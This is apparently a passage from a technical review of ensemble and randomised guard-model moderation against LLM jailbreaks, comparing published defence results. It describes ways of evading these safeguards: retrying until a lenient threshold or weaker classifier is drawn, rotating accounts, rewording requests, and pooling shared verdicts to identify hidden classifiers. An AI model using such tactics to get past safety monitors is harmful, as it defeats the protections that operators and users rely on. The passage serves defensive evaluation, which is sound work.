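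A moderation service could use the same method with one guard model by drawing the threshold τ afresh for each message. An attacker might then ask for less detail to keep the score low, which would be a benefit even if some requests got through. But without a penalty, the attacker could resend the original request until the service drew a lenient threshold, so with enough retries the service would be only as strict as the most lenient threshold in the range.

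The same formula gives the penalty needed to deter attackers when A and B are equally likely to be chosen. A message that fools only one of them gets through half the time, so the attacker gains on average from each attempt unless the loss from being blocked is larger than the gain from a success. An account ban is unlikely to be that large a loss if a new account is free.

Bans also affect innocent users. If a service banned each account after its first flagged message, a false-flag rate of 2% would lead to bans for 87% of innocent users within 100 messages, assuming false flags are independent. If the service waited for three flags, it would still ban 32% of them, and an attacker would have three tries per account, enough to get 55 of the 100 requests through. At the 0.05% rate of Anthropic's production system, a service that banned after the first flag would ban about 5% of innocent users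 within 100 messages. Strict penalties are therefore practical only if false flags are very rare or people review flags before the service acts.

### Fixing the draw in secret

A service could also stop retries from producing a new draw by assigning each account a classifier at random and keeping the choice secret. An attacker whose account has classifier A can then try different versions of a request but never gets a verdict from B. In the example, A and B each admit 50 of the 100 requests once the attacker has found the right versions.

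This is better than the 60 that eventually get through when the classifier is redrawn each time, but no better than using A for everyone. In general, an attacker who has explored a fixed classifier succeeds at a rate equal to that classifier's full risk, so the overall success rate is the average of the members' risks, which can't be lower than the risk of the best member. An attacker with several accounts will probably be assigned both classifiers, and can then get all 60 requests through.

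Alternatively, the service could calculate the choice from the message and a secret key, so that identical messages always go to the same classifier. Resending the same message would then not produce a new draw, but changing a word could. Even if the service could recognise every rewording of a request and send them all to one classifier, the attacker could still look for a version that fooled that classifier, and the service would again admit 50 requests on average.

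#### Hidden classifiers and disclosed draws

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, studied people who alter their data to get a favourable decision, such as a loan. They compared a hidden fixed classifier with a random choice among classifiers, where the classifiers and their odds are public. Their classifiers were decision trees, which reach a verdict through a series of simple tests. On three datasets about credit, card fraud and houses, choosing between two trees with equal odds was up to 8, 13 and 15 percentage points more accurate than using the best single tree.

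The draw reduced gaming for three reasons:

- Some people could afford to satisfy either tree but not both, so their chance of acceptance fell from 1 to ½.
- Others could afford to satisfy one tree, but not when this brought only an even chance of success.
- People whom one tree already accepted often did nothing, because a second acceptance wasn't worth the extra cost.

The first group corresponds to d in Dbouk and Shanbhag's theorem. The second corresponds to the spammer who gives up when an edit costs 3 and has only an even chance of bringing in 5. All three effects depend on cost. The random draw helped only when the cost of altering the data was neither too high for nearly everyone nor low enough for nearly everyone. Adding more than two trees brought little further benefit.

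Geary and Gouk then let people share the decisions they received, with 5% of the reports wrong. At first, a hidden fixed tree was at least as accurate as the disclosed draw, and much more accurate on two of the datasets. But on the card-fraud data, people had in effect identified the tree within 100 shared decisions, and its accuracy fell to that of a publicly known tree, below that of the draw. The draw kept its advantage under full disclosure because knowing the odds doesn't reveal the next outcome.

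These results are evidence against assigning each account one hidden classifier if attackers exchange notes, as people who share jailbreaks do. They also show that an operator doesn't have to keep secret which classifiers a random system chooses from. However, each person in these experiments received only one decision. They could learn more about the classifiers by pooling information, but they couldn't get another draw. A loan applicant may have to wait months before applying again, whereas a chatbot user can resend a message within seconds. Geary and Gouk add that random decisions raise questions of fairness, because two people with identical data can get different results.

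### Replacing the draw with a fixed rule

An even draw between A and B blocks a message with probability 0 if neither would flag it, ½ if one would, and 1 if both would. A service would get the same probabilities by running both classifiers and tossing a coin to choose between the any-flag rule and unanimity, which blocks only what both flag. In the example, the any-flag rule admits 20 requests and unanimity admits 60, while the draw admits 40, the average of the two.

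For any number of members and any odds, drawing member i with probability wᵢ is equivalent to taking a weighted vote with weights wᵢ and a threshold θ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Whatever θ is, the attacker's best version of a request is the one that members with the least total weight would flag, so learning θ in advance would not help the attacker choose a better version. The draw's misses and false flags are the averages, over θ, of those from votes with a fixed threshold.

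An average can't be better than everything that goes into it. So if an operator puts a fixed price on each miss and each false flag, at least one fixed vote costs no more than the draw. Suppose that a service receives 1,000 harmful requests, divided into groups in the same proportions as before, and one million harmless messages:

| Rule | Harmful requests admitted | Harmless messages refused |
|---|---|---|
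| Any-flag | 200 | 39,600 |
| Even draw, one try | 400 | 20,000 |
| Unanimity | 600 | 400 |

The any-flag rule produces 400 fewer misses than unanimity but 39,200 more false flags, or 98 for each miss prevented. The any-flag rule is best if a miss is more than 98 times as bad as a false flag, and unanimity is best if it is less than that. Drawing a classifier at random is never the only best choice, even before any retries.

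Choosing a classifier at random can be the best option if the operator can't afford to run both, since both fixed rules need both verdicts. It can also meet a strict limit on false flags that falls between the false-flag rates of two fixed rules, as in Barreno and colleagues' method. Adjusting the members' thresholds can usually meet the same limit without giving attackers a reason to retry.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which choosing a classifier at random can beat every single classifier without beating a fixed combination. In a version adapted to moderation, harmful requests are at 0 on a line and harmless ones are at −1 and +1, in equal numbers. Classifier A lets through only inputs to the left of −½, and classifier B only those to the right of +½. The attacker can move a harmful request by up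 to 1 in either direction.

Either classifier alone lets every attack through and refuses half of the harmless messages. An even draw between them stops half of the attacks and refuses no more harmless messages, because the attacker has to choose a direction before the draw. The any-flag rule stops every attack but refuses every harmless message, while unanimity accepts every harmless message but stops no attacks. The draw is halfway between these two rules. If attacks and harmless messages are equally common, and a missed attack is as bad as a false refusal, the draw and the two rules perform equally well.

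#### Drawing once and voting

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to remove the randomness. The designer draws many classifiers at random in advance, stores them, and always uses their majority vote. If an attacker's best version of a request would fool a randomly drawn classifier clearly less than half the time, most of the stored classifiers will catch it, so the majority vote will block it on every attempt. If it would fool a randomly drawn classifier more than half the time, the majority vote will probably always let it through.

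Suppose a service draws one of three members with equal probability for each attempt, and an attacker can fool only one member at a time. Each attempt succeeds one time in three, and five attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 87%. A majority vote of all three would block every attempt. But if the attacker can fool two members at once, the vote always fails, while the random draw still stops a third of attempts.

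When two classifiers are equally likely to be drawn, this method gives no guarantee for the 40 contested requests, because their success rate is exactly one half. The operator has to decide how to treat a request that only one classifier flags, which is again the choice between the any-flag rule and unanimity.

The guarantee can also require a very large number of stored draws. If the attacker can choose from a million versions and the designer wants the guarantee to cover success rates of up to 40% with a 1% failure probability, the formula requires well over 100,000 draws. This isn't a problem with a handful of guard models, since the service can run each one once and count the verdicts exactly.

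In an experiment on CIFAR-10, far fewer copies were enough. Ahmadi and colleagues started from an image classifier that used new random filters for every input. They trained 11 versions with filters fixed in advance and took a majority vote. Across three kinds of attack, this vote was 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote over 30 runs of the original with fresh random filters. Some of the gain probably comes from training each version for its own fixed filters rather than from removing randomness.

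## How multi-classifier moderation has fared against jailbreaks

Support for random selection comes mostly from theory and from experiments with spam filters and image classifiers. Tests of combined safeguards against jailbreaks are newer and differ in how much freedom they give the attacker. Some use a fixed list of prompts. Others use transferred attacks, built against a different system or against the main model with no safeguard running. A few let the attacker adapt to the combined system.

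### Why the opponent matters

Testing on a fixed list of jailbreak prompts measures only coverage, because nobody in the test looks for the weakest classifier, finds a way around the specialist classifiers, or resends a message until chance lets it through. Such a test can still reveal weaknesses, since any attacker can copy a prompt that works.

How well a safeguard appears to work can depend on the attack. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the same likelihood filter completely stopped one automated attack and did nothing against another.

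In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared nine guardrails, some in two versions, for a total of 13 configurations. They placed each one around Llama-3-8B and ran nine attacks, three of each kind. The table gives average attack success rates without a guardrail and with GuardReasoner, which did best overall when it checked prompts.

| Opponent | No guardrail | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|
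| Fixed prompts | 11.6% | 5.7% |
| Attacks tuned to the main model alone | 8.3% | 2.7% |
| Adaptive attacks | 51.0% | 32.0% |

The average for adaptive attacks combines very different results. GuardReasoner cut the success rates of two adaptive attacks from 13% to 3% and from 49% to 1%. The third attack, which uses a conversation of several messages, succeeded 91% of the time without a guardrail and 92% of the time with GuardReasoner. Eleven of the 13 configurations let through more than 90% of this attack's attempts, and the best let through 64%. Attackers can choose their method, so the 92% success rate matters more than the average.

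SmoothLLM, one of the nine guardrails, is a kind of ensemble that works like the aggregator in the seven-member stack. It raised the average attack success rate from 23.7% to 30.3%. The whole increase came from one fixed set of conversations, where the rate rose from 23% to 89%. Wang and colleagues suggest that SmoothLLM helps mainly against one type of attack, which would explain why it didn't help against others but not why it made this set of attacks more successful.

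Classifiers' performance against attacks can be compared fairly only when they wrongly flag harmless prompts at the same rate. WildGuard allowed 14.3% of attacks when it read only prompts and 15.8% when it also read answers. But the prompt-only version wrongly flagged more than 10% of a set of borderline harmless prompts, compared with less than 5% for the version that also read answers, so its small advantage may only reflect stricter flagging.

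### Small ensembles on fixed prompts

MoJE, an IBM system from 2024, was an early ensemble for detecting jailbreaks. It combined boosted decision trees and logistic regression, both much simpler than a language model. It gave a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt 99.47% of the time (an AUROC of 0.9947), well above Llama Guard's rate.

Such figures can be too optimistic. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho et al., 2026) cites a finding that AUROC can be up to 8.4 points higher on ordinary test sets than on a whole dataset left out of training. The paper's own ensemble had a similar problem with new data.

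#### GuardNet

GuardNet averages the scores of three small neural networks with about 15 million parameters each. The first, v3, produces few false flags. The second, v9, caught every jailbreak in the developers' own test but flagged more harmless prompts. The third sorts prompts into 14 types of attack and one harmless class, and its score is the probability that a prompt is not harmless. It performed poorly as a classifier on its own. The system takes about 50 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary processor.

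On 50 test prompts written by a language model, the GuardNet ensemble reached an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for v3 and 0.81 for v9. This lead depends on the threshold, since the ensemble scored 0.92 at a threshold of 0.65 but only 0.77 at the usual 0.5.

Neves and colleagues say they calibrated the 0.65 threshold on a separate set. However, according to the caption to their results chart, the F1 scores are the highest they found by trying different thresholds on the same 50 prompts. They warn elsewhere in the paper that this practice gives overly optimistic results. They chose the members' scores the same way, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour the ensemble, but 50 prompts are very few. The reported scores are consistent with a test of 20 attacks and 30 harmless prompts. If that was the split, the ensemble made three errors at its best threshold and v3 made five, so the improvement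 is two prompts.

It is also unclear whether the two had equal false-flag rates. Neves and colleagues list 10% for both, but the ensemble could not have both a 10% false-flag rate and an F1 of 0.92 on a test with that split, so these figures probably come from different thresholds.

Combining networks did not always help. An earlier ensemble wrongly flagged 33% of the harmless prompts and scored 0.78, less than v3 alone. A later candidate scored 0.87, the same as v3, even though it has the same listed members, averaging rule and threshold as the final system. Wider training data made a much larger difference during development, raising a single network's F1 on unseen prompts from 0.46 to 0.87 with no change to the network's design.

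Neves and colleagues then tested GuardNet on 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors, a public benchmark. It caught 85% of the harmful prompts but flagged 53% of the harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.71. They again chose the threshold, now 0.80, on the test data. The F1 of v3 was 0.667, the score a classifier would get by flagging every prompt when half are harmful.

AUROC gives a better comparison here because it doesn't depend on one threshold. The ensemble scored 0.747 and v3 scored 0.650. Neves and colleagues report that the ensemble kept its advantage across all thresholds, so it caught more harmful prompts than v3 at equal false-flag rates. This is the best evidence that the ensemble improved on one of its members. But Neves and colleagues don't report the AUROC of v9 or the third network on this benchmark, and the ensemble needs about three times v3's computation.

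This second test is also weak evidence about jailbreaks, because JBB-Behaviors consists of undisguised harmful requests and harmless counterparts. One outside detector, protectai-v2, had a perfect F1 on the first 50 prompts and an F1 of zero on the benchmark. Neves and colleagues take this as evidence that it had memorised known attacks. Another possible reason is that the detector was built to detect manipulation, and undisguised requests contain none.

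Larger general-purpose models did better than GuardNet. Llama-3.1-8B caught 91% of the harmful prompts and flagged 8% of the harmless ones, although its reported F1 of 0.81 doesn't match those rates, which would give 0.91. GuardNet's main advantage is that it runs about 400 times faster than such models on the same processor.

#### FORTRESS

*FORTRESS* (Chang and Tsai, 2025) searches a database for known prompts similar in meaning to the input, measures how statistically unusual the input is, and consults a general language model. It weights these three signals differently for each input, as a gate does in a mixture of experts. Operators can cover a new threat by adding examples to the database, without retraining a model.

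FORTRESS reached an F1 of 91.6 over nine safety benchmarks and ran more than five times as fast as leading fine-tuned classifiers. But an F1 score doesn't determine the false-flag rate. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, 91.6 could mean catching 85% of the harmful prompts with no false flags, or catching all of them and wrongly flagging 18% of the harmless ones. The score also doesn't show whether the combination beats its best component at the same false-flag rate.

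Each signal might fail against attackers who adapt. The lookup works best on prompts that resemble earlier ones, and jailbreaks don't have to be statistically unusual. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a simple filter for unusual text let through every prompt from eight of the nine attacks and 62% of those from the ninth. FORTRESS uses a more elaborate version of this signal and can still use the other two if that one fails.

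Adding signals can also worsen detection. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared six guardrails for AI agents that act in the physical world and found that naively merging text with other kinds of input diluted the evidence of harm.

### More caution or better discrimination

A combination of defences can block more attacks simply by refusing more requests of every kind. In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) separate this effect from better judgment. They asked models that read both images and text how likely each was to refuse harmful and harmless requests, with and without various defences.

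They found two patterns:

- **Safety shift:** the model becomes more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests. Safety reminders in the model's instructions and extra safety training mostly had this effect.
- **Harmfulness discrimination:** the gap between the two refusal rates widens. Rewriting the request before the model answers it, for example by first stating its intention, tended to do this.

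A safety shift is like lowering a classifier's threshold, while better discrimination is like using a more accurate classifier. Long and colleagues combined defences of the same type and of different types. Confusingly, they call same-type combinations "inter-mechanism" and mixed ones "intra-mechanism".

The table shows two of their combinations on LLaVA-1.5-13B. The first pair adds examples of refusals to the instructions and uses a safer method for choosing the next word, both of which make the model more cautious. The second pair is mixed, combining a reminder to be responsible with a step that states the request's intention. "Harmful" gives the share of harmful requests the model refused, and "harmless" the share of harmless requests it answered.

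| Defence | MM-SafetyBench: harmful | MM-SafetyBench: harmless | MOSSBench: harmful | MOSSBench: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 97% | 30% | 96% |
| Refusal examples | 25% | 96% | 52% | 92% |
| Safer word choice | 12% | 96% | 42% | 93% |
| Both of these | 40% | 96% | 62% | 78% |
| Reminder | 18% | 96% | 47% | 92% |
| Stated intention | 11% | 96% | 26% | 97% |
| Both of these | 27% | 96% | 49% | 90% |

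On MM-SafetyBench, the model answered 96% of harmless requests whether it used either member of a pair alone or both together, but it refused more harmful requests with each pair than with the pair's better member. With the first pair, it refused 40% of harmful requests, compared with 25% for the better member alone.

MOSSBench includes harmless requests that look sensitive, so it exposes mistaken refusals that the first dataset misses. The first pair refused 22% of these requests, compared with 8% for its better member. The mixed pair refused 10%, but it blocked only two percentage points more harm than the reminder alone. Whether a combination appears to improve judgment therefore depends heavily on how hard the harmless examples are to classify.

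These tests used fixed prompts, and Long and colleagues did not include external classifiers. They identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "I am sorry", which can miscount both refusals and answers. Their results are a reason to compare a combination with its individual members on difficult harmless requests, but they don't show how guard models would behave when combined.

### Sets of guard models under the any-flag rule

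Luo and Han (2026) tested combinations of guard models in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. They note that earlier comparisons, including the one by Wang and colleagues, never examined how to combine defences. Despite the paper's title, their system is a stack, not an escalation cascade.

They started with 19 attacks and 15 defences and chose five attacks that worked well on models without added defences. For guards that read the prompt, the table shows the average reduction in attack success on two older models, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5. It also shows the change in a quality score for ordinary answers from three other models. Wrongly refusing a request lowers this score.

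| Guards | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 70.1% | −6.7% |
| WildGuard | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard | 82.3% | −7.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard | 86.7% | −9.6% |
| All three | 94.2% | −9.9% |

Adding Prompt Guard 2 to WildGuard cut the remaining attack success from 20.1% to 13.3% of its original level, with no further loss of answer quality. Prompt Guard 2 needs little extra computation because it has only 86 million parameters, compared with WildGuard's 7 billion. Pairing it with gpt-oss-safeguard stopped slightly more attacks than WildGuard alone and harmed ordinary answers less. These are the clearest gains from combining guard models in any of the jailbreak tests. But Luo and Han did not equalise the false-flag rates, and answer quality is only a rough substitute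 for them.

#### How much the guards overlap

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the guards' failures overlap. If the three guards that read the prompt had failed independently, attack success would have been about 2.8%, but it was 5.8%. For three guards that read the answer (Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner), independent failures would have given 3.2%, but attack success was 13.3%. Both calculations are approximate because they use averages over different attacks.

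The difference may come from Prompt Guard 2, which checks for signs of manipulation, whereas the other guards classify content as harmful or harmless. This would fit the earlier evidence that ensemble members complement each other better when they use different information. Adding GuardReasoner, which has 8 billion parameters, to the other two answer guards increased the reduction by only three percentage points.

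#### Newer models and harmless prompts

Luo and Han then tried three combinations on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using a different set of harmful requests. This time they also measured false refusals on 250 harmless prompts. Combining Prompt Guard 2 with WildGuard cut attack success by 90.4% on GPT-5.4-mini and 84.8% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and refused 1.2% of the harmless prompts on both.

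The largest combination used five guards and a safety reminder. It reduced attack success by 100% on one model and 96.3% on the other, but refused 7.6% and 8.0% of the harmless prompts, respectively. Without any defence, both models answered all of the harmless prompts. Luo and Han report no results for single guards in this part of the study, so it is unclear how much of the reduction a good single guard would have achieved.

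Luo and Han acknowledge that choosing attacks on undefended models may miss attacks aimed at particular defences. Their study is therefore closer to a test with transferred attacks than to one with an adaptive attacker. It shows that several guards can recognise more existing jailbreaks than one can.

### How test rules change the score

Published attack success rates often aren't comparable because researchers count attempts differently. One study might report the share of all attempts that succeed, while another reports the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the first rate would be 10% and the second would be 88% after 20 attempts per request.

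Luo and Han measured this effect with plain harmful requests, without a jailbreak or a guard. They counted a request as successful if the model complied at least once:

| Attempts per request | Vicuna-7B | GPT-3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 46% | 5% |
| 15 | 83% | 56% | 5% |
| 36 | 94% | 63% | 6% |
| 80 | 98% | 67% | 9% |

These results also bear on random selection, since a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. If it refuses a request, it may answer when an attacker repeats it. Repetition almost completely defeated Vicuna's refusals but had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4.

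Studies also measure different parts of the system. Wang and colleagues report both the attack success rate and the share of attacks that pass the guardrail. When they used a filter for unusual text, almost all the protection came from the main model. The filter let through 95.8% of the attacks, and the attack success rate was 23.9% with the filter and 23.7% with the main model alone.

Most of these studies use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, which adds another source of error. *PandaGuard* (2025), which tested 49 language models with 19 attacks, reports reliability problems in such judgments. Luo and Han found no consensus on which judging method best matches human opinion. A small difference between two systems from separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one is safer.

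### Results against adaptive attackers

Combined systems have a mixed record against adaptive attackers. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues report defeating a safeguard pipeline with a staged attack. The seven-member stack and Anthropic's latest cascade held up much better against the attackers they faced.

The table sets these results beside the tests with weaker opponents and the jailbreak tests of Aegis's members.

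| System | Arrangement | Opponent | Result | What the result cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardNet | Averaged scores | Fixed prompts | F1 of 0.92 on 50 prompts, 0.71 on a public benchmark | Resistance to new jailbreaks |
| FORTRESS | Signals with changing weights | Fixed benchmarks | F1 of 91.6 | Gain over its best component at equal false flags |
| Pairs tested by Long and colleagues | Two defences inside one model | Fixed prompts | Up to 40% of harmful requests refused, compared with 25% for the better member, at equal false refusals on one dataset | How external classifiers combine |
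| Guard sets tested by Luo and Han | Any-flag | Attacks chosen on undefended models | Two guards cut attack success by 86.7%, the better one alone by 79.9% | Resistance to attacks aimed at the guards |
| Aegis | Single members | Two automated attacks | At most 33% success after training | Effect of weights or random selection |
| Seven-member stack | Stack | Adaptive automated search | 2.3% success, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone | Whether two guard models would help each other |
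| Anthropic's cascade with a probe | Cascade | Adaptive red-teamers | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts | Gain over its best member |

Only the test of the seven-member stack compares a whole combination with its best member under adaptive attack. The combination was not measurably better, but the guard model performed so well alone that little improvement was possible.

### The missing test of random selection

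None of these studies compares random selection, the any-flag rule and a single classifier at equal false-flag rates and equal computation. Nvidia never tested Aegis's random selection against attacks, and the image experiments allowed only one attempt per image.

Luo and Han come closest to testing a random draw between guards, since they tested single guards and any-flag sets on the same attacks. Their results allow a rough estimate for a service that picks Prompt Guard 2 or WildGuard with equal chances for each attempt. An attacker who tries many times would often get the weaker guard, so the attack success rate would probably be close to the 46% seen with Prompt Guard 2 alone, or even higher. The rate is 20.1% with WildGuard alone and 13.3% with the any-flag rule. The draw would halve the number of WildGuard runs but greatly reduce protection. A draw between two equally strong guards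 might do better.

A fair experiment would also have to give each arrangement the same amount of compute. With the compute needed to run one guard model with 8 billion parameters, a service could instead pick randomly between two models of that size for each input, or run two models with 4 billion parameters under the any-flag rule. The experimenters would set the thresholds so that all three systems wrongly flagged the same share of ordinary traffic, then give adaptive attackers equal time and equal numbers of attempts against each. They should report the attackers' success after one attempt and after many.
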